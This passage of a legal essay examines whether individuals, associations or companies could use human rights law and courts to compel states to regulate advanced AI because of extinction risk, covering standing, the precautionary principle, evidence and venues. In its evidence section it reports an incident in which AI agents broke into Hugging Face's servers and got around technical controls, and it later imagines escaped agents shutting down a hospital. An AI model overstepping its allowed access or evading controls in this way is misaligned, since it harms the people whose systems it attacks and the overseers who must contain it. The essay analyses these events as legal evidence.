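Strict standing rules are a poor way to prevent such rulings. If a personally affected claimant, such as a farmer with contaminated fields, had brought the golden rice case, the judges could still have made the same mistake. How much evidence judges require and how specific their orders are matter more. The Dutch and German judges in the climate cases set or demanded targets and left the means to the government. But open standing lets more of these cases reach a judge, and a claimant who has suffered no harm brings fewer concrete facts for the judge to examine.

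People also object that nobody has chosen the claimant. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss interviewed lawyers and other advocates who work to protect humanity from existential risks, especially from AI. They want to represent future generations, who cannot tell them what to do, as one interviewee pointed out. Critics say the movement distracts from injustice today, and some future people might agree.

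India gives this objection some support. Judges there opened the courts mainly to help poor people who could not sue for themselves. Gauri found that by the 2000s claimants from advantaged groups were more likely to win fundamental rights cases than claimants from marginalised groups, reversing the pattern of the 1980s. If anyone can sue on the public's behalf, the people who do so will often be educated and wealthy.

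Courts can reduce the problem by checking an association's members, funding and purpose. They can do less about an incompetent claimant, who may lose a case that a better one would have won and leave a ruling that hurts everyone else. This matters more for extinction than for most dangers, because people might get few chances to bring a good case.

### What the right-holder gives up

A person who holds a right can usually decide whether to enforce it, settle or drop the matter. When an official sues instead, the official makes those decisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could settle with OpenAI for a payment and some promises, and a Californian who thought the promises worthless would have no right to insist on a trial.

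Officials also have their state's finances to consider. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. This conflict of interest did not stop Bonta from suing, but a state that depends on an industry's growth has a reason to ask for better monitoring rather than a halt.

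An attorney general is a particularly poor substitute when the complaint is about the state itself. In his suit, Bonta accuses a company of breaking the law, whereas the resident's complaint is that the law is too weak or that officials do not enforce it. The state's own lawyer is unlikely to bring that case, but an association like Urgenda can, and so can another state, at least in Strasbourg.

Relying on a substitute may weaken human rights even when the substitute is well chosen. Mayer argues that human rights normally protect individuals against policies that serve the general interest. If a court applies them without identifying anyone the state has wronged, they lose this special force and become another way to argue about what the general interest is. On this view, campaigners against climate change should rely more on public law, such as statutes that set emissions targets, and less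 on individual rights.

Mayer's reason for this advice is that nobody is a victim of one government's failure to cut emissions. A single country's emissions spread so widely and mix with so many others that they make almost no difference to any particular person. Mayer estimates, in a thought experiment, that excess emissions by the United Kingdom would warm the planet by about one hundred-thousandth of a degree. Even someone who knew everything about the future could not identify anyone those emissions had harmed.

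This is much less true of AI. If one company's system killed everyone, someone who knew all the facts could trace every death to it, and perhaps to the government that could have stopped the company but didn't. The victims would be as real as those of an exploding rubbish tip. Mayer thinks human rights lose their special force without a victim, but an association that sued on these people's behalf before the catastrophe would be enforcing individuals' rights, so its claim could keep that force. The claim could still lose it in practice if the association argued only that restraining AI would be good for society and never mentioned what the state owes to each person.

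## A human rights complaint about advanced AI

Tamlyn Hunt, the four nonprofits in California and the state's attorney general all sued companies. A human rights complaint would accuse a state of failing to protect people's lives. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, make the fullest argument for such a complaint in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They have a good answer to the objection that the danger is uncertain, but they hardly discuss who could bring a complaint.

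### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Their argument has three steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
2. Courts and UN bodies have made precaution part of the right to life.
3. States must therefore act against the risk of extinction from AI without waiting for proof that the risk is real.

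The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues note that later treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety extend it to human health. They also recall that small island states argued for precaution in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," one of their ambassadors said. The same reasoning applies to extinction, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until everyone was dead.

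Even so, it is doubtful that precaution is a general principle of international law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body, ruling on hormones in beef, said that the principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle of international law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. In a case about asbestos, for example, the WTO's judges held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists when it restricts a product, but the ruling does not require governments to act on such advice. The best authority for a duty to act is a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which said that states sponsoring seabed mining must respond to "plausible indications of potential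 risks".

A claimant could avoid this dispute by relying on the right to life alone, which already obliges states to regulate dangerous activities and deal with foreseeable threats. The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on this right endorses precaution only for the environment, but its lead author, Yuval Shany, said that states have to deal with the causes of a violation because acting at the last minute is too late.

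Druzin and colleagues sometimes claim more than these authorities support. They cite the Torres Strait case to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the islanders lost on the right to life, partly because the harm was still 10 to 15 years away. The case is better evidence that the Committee will hear such a complaint than that it will uphold one. The 2025 judgment on waste near Naples supports their argument more, because the Strasbourg court applied precaution to the right to life itself, although only to a danger that nobody disputed.

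Cost is another difficulty. The Rio Declaration asks for "cost-effective" measures, which Druzin and colleagues take to mean the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety. On their reading, a state does not first have to show that the safety is worth the expense. In support, they cite Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. But a state that chooses the cheapest measures must still decide how much safety to aim for. A rule that delayed every new AI system by a year might be the cheapest way to reach a certain level of safety and still lead to the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

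### Who the duty protects

Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law to other parts of international law because its tribunals can already hear complaints. They expect litigants to use those tribunals to test the duty, as climate campaigners have. They do not say which litigants would qualify.

The omission matters because they treat two separate requirements as one. They criticise the Strasbourg court for demanding too much certainty, citing *Osman*, about the family a teacher attacked, and *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997), in which people living near a Swiss nuclear power station objected to its new licence. The judges ruled against the neighbours because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific, grave and imminent danger. Precaution could relax the requirement that a danger be imminent, and perhaps the amount of proof needed. It cannot relax the requirement that the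 danger be specific, which concerns whom the danger threatens. Even if all scientists agreed that AI was likely to kill everyone, the danger would be no more specific to the resident than it is now.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, go further and assert that people already have a right to have their governments protect them from catastrophic harm caused by AI. They say people hold this right as individuals, as members of communities and as a species. Their paper is mainly about whether humans could still switch off a dangerous AI system if the law recognised it as a person. They conclude that a reversible shutdown would be lawful, since human safety would outweigh the system's liberty. The right to protection is one side of that balance, so they spend only a few paragraphs on it.

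Those paragraphs are not enough to establish a right of the species. To show that a state can be responsible when someone else does the killing, Alexander and Simon cite *Osman*, where the duty protected identified individuals and the family still lost. They also rely on the ban on genocide, but the Genocide Convention covers national, ethnic, racial and religious groups and requires an intent to destroy the group. If an AI system killed everyone as a side effect of some other aim, the killing would not meet that definition. The right to state protection from other people also does not exist everywhere, as Joshua DeShaney's case showed in the United States.

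Their use of *Osman* does raise a useful question about how to describe an AI system. If the system is like a violent man, the state must protect the people he is known to threaten, but if building it is like running a rubbish tip full of methane, the state must regulate the activity to protect anyone it might kill. The resident should choose the second description, because it avoids an argument about whether a machine can be an attacker and focuses on the developers, whom a state can license and inspect.

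The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu raises a more basic doubt in *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* (2021), arguing that the harms human rights law already recognises are the easiest to address of those AI will cause, and that the worst may be harms the law has no way to describe. Extinction fits this argument only partly, because the law can describe each death, though it has no claimant for the generations who would never be born. A slow loss of human control might be a better example, because there may be no moment at which anyone's right is clearly breached. Liu wants other safeguards alongside human rights, so that one may catch a danger that another misses. The resident can still reasonably make the complaint, but Liu's argument is a good reason not to depend on it.

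### Whether the danger is speculative

The American legal scholar John McGinnis argued against regulation in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He thought the risks were neither imminent nor probable, so regulators could not tell which research was dangerous and would hold up useful work. He also warned that national rules could give rogue states an advantage and that nobody could verify an international ban. He preferred that governments subsidise safer kinds of AI, which would also teach them more about the dangers.

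An article in Lawfare answers a similar argument by pointing out that regulators in other fields have never waited for exact probabilities. But a court still needs some evidence, and until recently most officials thought there was very little. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, written in 2025, described policymakers as inclined to dismiss the concerns as speculative. It agreed that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but warned that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached human intelligence.

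The UN human rights chief, Türk (2026), took a different view in *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council in September 2026. He said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about existential risk, and called for cast-iron guarantees, independent verification, and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the Council cannot bind states. The speech is also weak evidence of the danger, because it relies on what insiders have said. It is more useful as evidence of what governments know. A state's duty depends partly on what its officials knew or should have known, so a government whose delegate attended the speech would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

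### The evidence a court could use

A claimant at the end of 2026 could offer several kinds of evidence, and they prove different things.

Surveys show what researchers believe. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This supports a claim about catastrophe more than one about extinction, which a nuclear war might not cause. It also doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, which other surveys do ask. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, the plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit said that over half of the experts in a survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Even if all the others had answered zero, the average would have been at least 5%. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer.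 If only one in five of those invited had replied, half of the respondents would have been just a tenth of those invited. A judge also can't learn from a survey alone whether the respondents have good reasons for their numbers.

Developers' own statements are harder to dismiss, because companies rarely gain by calling their products deadly. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. But a company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Some statements are also old or flippant. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

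Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a November filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a filing deserves more weight than a conference remark because a company can be liable for misleading investors. However, companies also tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings so that investors cannot complain later. The statement shows how large Anthropic thinks the harm could be, but not how likely.

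Incident reports are the only evidence of what AI systems have actually done. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and gained full access to one, according to Katanich in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot and acknowledged that agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things no one told them to do. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that the evidence be kept.

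The attack killed nobody, and breaking into a server is far from causing human extinction, but the attack is evidence about one step in the argument, the failure of safeguards. If a 1% risk of extinction comes from multiplying five steps of 40% each, and the attack persuades a judge that safeguards have an 80% chance of failing, the total doubles to about 2% (0.4⁴ × 0.8). The judge would still be guessing about the other four steps. But McGinnis's objection is weaker than it was in 2022, because regulators can now point to particular systems and failures.

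A claimant must also show how AI would lead to the harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) criticizes warnings of extinction as mostly vague about how today's systems would become a threat to humanity. Chin traces six kinds of risk from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that can help to make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass death. The German woman who asked her country's constitutional court to restrain the particle collider lacked this kind of work.

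The most authoritative general source is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support. Its first edition, in January 2025, found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition appeared in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The UN now also has a scientific panel on AI. According to The Next Web, the panel's preliminary report in July found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the understanding needed to govern them.

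The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives judges much more to rely on. It draws on decades of measurements, it assigns defined probabilities to words such as "likely", and governments approve its summaries line by line. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. A government that has approved such a statement can hardly deny it in court, which is one reason Switzerland did not dispute it. No government has approved a comparable statement about extinction from AI.

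This difference would matter more before some bodies than others. In the collider case, the German court asked for an intelligible account of how the disaster could happen, and the safety report and Chin's work together come close to providing one. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected the Tahitians' complaint because scientists disagreed about whether France's nuclear tests could cause a catastrophe. Under that approach, a report that describes disagreement among experts would help the government more than the claimant.

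### The suits so far

People have asked American courts to restrain AI because of catastrophic risk since at least June 2023, when anonymous plaintiffs filed the suit that cited the expert survey. They wanted a judge to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and further development until the company accepted an independent council and other safeguards. But the injury they claimed for themselves was the loss of their private data. A Florida woman brought a similar case in 2024, again pairing a danger to everyone with a smaller injury of her own. Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots* reports that her complaint combined privacy violations with warnings about AI that surpasses human intelligence.

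The four nonprofits that sued in November 2026 go further, seeking an order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best current one. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policies on AI safety and computer security. In the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, they argue that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable, let alone products "that could kill us all".

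OpenAI has already argued against this kind of claim in Hunt's Hawaii lawsuit. It said that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that a court could not settle the matter without weighing policy interests that affect all of society, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The nonprofits have a better reply than Hunt did, because they can point to real break-ins. But break-ins justify an order to prevent more of them, which the judge could grant while refusing the freeze.

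State governments are asking for similar orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that are suing over harm to chatbot users also want to bar the company from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. In all these cases the plaintiffs are suing companies, and none accuses a government of breaching anyone's right to life.

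### Three applicants

The table shows how such an accusation would fare in a hypothetical case where AI systems under development in one European country have a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The government has received credible warnings but leaves safety to the developers. Three applicants might complain: an ordinary resident, an association with 10,000 members that campaigns for AI safety, and a company whose servers were hacked by a developer's AI agents, as happened to Hugging Face. The table also shows how each would fare in an American federal court if the same facts arose there.

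| | Resident | Association | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A 1% risk of death | A 1% risk of death for each member | A break-in that has already happened |
| European Court of Human Rights | Fails if applicants must stand out from the public, but otherwise could pass | Fails unless the Court extends its climate rule | Could pass, but not on the right to life |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Could pass as an extreme case | Fails, because only individuals may complain | Fails for the same reason |
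| US federal court | May have an injury, but no constitutional right to protection | The same, if one member could sue alone | Passes against the developer, for the break-in |

The resident's best argument in Strasbourg is that the state has failed to regulate a dangerous activity, because that duty does not depend on the risk on any particular day. An argument based on *Osman* would be harder to win. In that kind of case, British judges accepted a 5% risk of suicide over a few days as real, but the resident faces a 1% risk over ten years, or about 1 in 365,000 on an average day.

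Victim status is the larger obstacle. If the judges followed the purpose of the Swiss tests and asked what distinguishes the resident from everyone else, no amount of evidence of danger would help. If the risk were 50% instead of 1%, it would be higher for everyone by the same amount, and the resident would still be no different from the neighbours. The test would therefore not measure how much danger an applicant faces.

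The UN Human Rights Committee might be more receptive, because it accepts that in extreme cases a general danger can be a personal one. It would still require a real risk, and it has usually required an imminent one.

Having 10,000 members in danger doesn't help the association in Strasbourg, because each member's risk is still 1%. Its best argument is that if the Court turned away both the association and the resident, nobody could bring a complaint. Before the UN Committee, the members would have to sign the complaint themselves, as 6,588 Dutch citizens did over nuclear missiles.

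California's courts let associations sue more readily than federal courts do. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a medical association sue an insurer under the unfair competition law because its staff had spent working hours responding to the insurer's policy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the abortion drug case a year later, holding that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money. This difference probably explains why the four nonprofits went to a state court and said that AI had forced them to divert resources.

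The company can easily show that it is affected. The European Convention protects companies' property and, to some extent, the privacy of their premises and correspondence, so it could complain that the state had no effective rules against such attacks. But a company has no life to protect, and its complaint would be about its servers. An American judge would also distinguish the danger of another attack from the danger of extinction. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop, could seek damages but could not get an order against future chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Likewise, the company could claim compensation for the attack, but would need evidence that the agents might return before it could get an order to contain them. Repeated escapes would supply that evidence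 but would not entitle the company to an order against extinction.

A bereaved family may be a more effective applicant than any of these three. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family would be victims in the ordinary sense. Their complaint would concern the right to life, and a court could find that the state had failed to license and supervise AI development. Rules that the state then introduced would protect everybody. But it would be perverse if the law could respond to a danger to everyone only after it had killed somebody, and some catastrophes might come without such a warning.

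### Individual protection through general measures

The Swiss climate case requires a pressing need to protect the applicant individually. This requirement seems to make no sense for a runaway AI system, since a state cannot protect the resident without protecting everyone else. One might conclude that the resident is asking for a public policy rather than the protection of a right.

Courts have often found that a state breached one person's right by omitting a measure that would have protected many, so the conclusion does not follow. A gas-extraction system at the Istanbul rubbish tip would have protected the whole slum, and the judges still held that its absence violated Maşallah Öneryıldız's rights. In that case, "individual" described who was entitled to protection, not how the state had to provide it. The Court's own test supports this reading, because under it the need for individual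 protection arises where reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The other reading, which requires the applicant to need some special measure, would give strange results. In an engineered pandemic, a state could meet that need by giving the resident a vaccine or a mask. If no vaccine were possible and only stricter control of AI could prevent the pandemic, the resident would need the state's help more but have a weaker claim to it. The better view is that when no personal precaution is available, general measures are the only form individual protection can take.

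The Austrian fossil fuel case showed that the resident must still leave the choice of measure to the state, which might prefer licensing, mandatory off-switches like those Alexander and Simon discuss, or McGinnis's subsidies. The resident could argue that the state has chosen no measure, or that its chosen measures plainly cannot work.

In the EU, the first of these arguments is no longer available. Chin notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, although Druzin and colleagues say that the AI Act does not directly address extinction. A resident of France would therefore have to show that these rules are inadequate, which is harder than showing that there are none. The European Commission enforces the rules, but the EU has not joined the Convention, so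 the complaint would have to be against France for failing to do more.

### Many developers

The possibility that the fatal system might come from another country is a poor excuse for a government to do nothing. Suppose five developers in five countries each create an independent 0.2% risk of extinction, for a total of about 1%. If one country stops its developer, the risk to everyone falls to about 0.8%. In a country of 60 million people, that saves 120,000 lives on average.

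The figure could be too high or too low. If the other four hire the engineers and finish the project, restraint may only delay the catastrophe. If they had been cutting corners to keep up with the fifth, their own risks may fall too. A claimant needs evidence about which outcome is more likely, and competition between the United States and China makes the first hard to rule out.

In the Swiss case, the Strasbourg court rejected the argument that one country's share of emissions was too small to matter. It said that a state is responsible if reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A fall in risk from 1% to 0.8% would probably meet that test. An American court would ask whether the order was likely to remedy the plaintiff's injury, and might not think that removing a fifth of the risk was enough. The nonprofits in California have reduced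 this problem by suing five leading companies together, but their suit leaves out developers in China.

Tracing harm to one company could be difficult even after it happens. Chin distinguishes risks that come from a single AI system from those that arise when several interact, where nobody can trace the harm to one of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second modifies it, and agents built by a third persuade it to attack a power grid. Each company could blame the others, although a developer in California may not defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Athrappully. A complaint against a state avoids most of this problem. The state may be responsible for all three companies, and the question is whether its rules would have reduced the danger, whichever system did the damage.

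### Where a complaint could go

Druzin and colleagues present the existing human rights tribunals as an advantage, but the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers, have largely stayed outside their jurisdiction. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country is subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

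Another government could complain to the Committee about the United States, which has accepted that procedure. States have never used it, and it offers at most an attempt at a friendly settlement. Individuals can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States, although the Commission can only make recommendations. In 2005 a group of Inuit asked it to hold the United States responsible for climate change. The Commission declined to proceed the following year, saying their information was not enough to show whether there had been a violation. A petition about AI could fail for the same reason. No comparable body can hear a complaint against China.

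People in some other countries have better options. Canada accepts complaints to the UN Committee, Britain accepts the Strasbourg court, and France accepts both. Britain matters most because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. A British resident could complain that Britain does not regulate the laboratory properly, but someone in Kenya could not, since the Strasbourg court generally ignores effects on people abroad. UN bodies take a broader view. In a 2021 decision on a case brought by Greta Thunberg and 15 others, the Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that a state can be responsible for its emissions' effects on children in other countries, but it rejected the case because the group had not tried national courts first.

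Delay is a problem in all of these places. The Swiss women applied to Strasbourg in 2020 and received a judgment in 2024. AI companies release new models every few months, so a ruling might concern systems that the developers replaced long before. A claimant would need an emergency order, which the Strasbourg court refused in the collider case.

A national court can act faster, and the Netherlands may be the most promising place to try. Dutch judges let associations rely on the right to life on behalf of the whole population, as Urgenda did. The country also has some influence over AI development elsewhere, because the makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. An association could argue that the state must use its control over exports of those machines to reduce the danger to people in the Netherlands. Türk's speech supports this argument, because he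 asked countries in the supply chain, as well as those that host developers, to agree on red lines. The Dutch government would answer that export policy is a matter of diplomacy and security, and that a court order would not stop the chips already in use from working.
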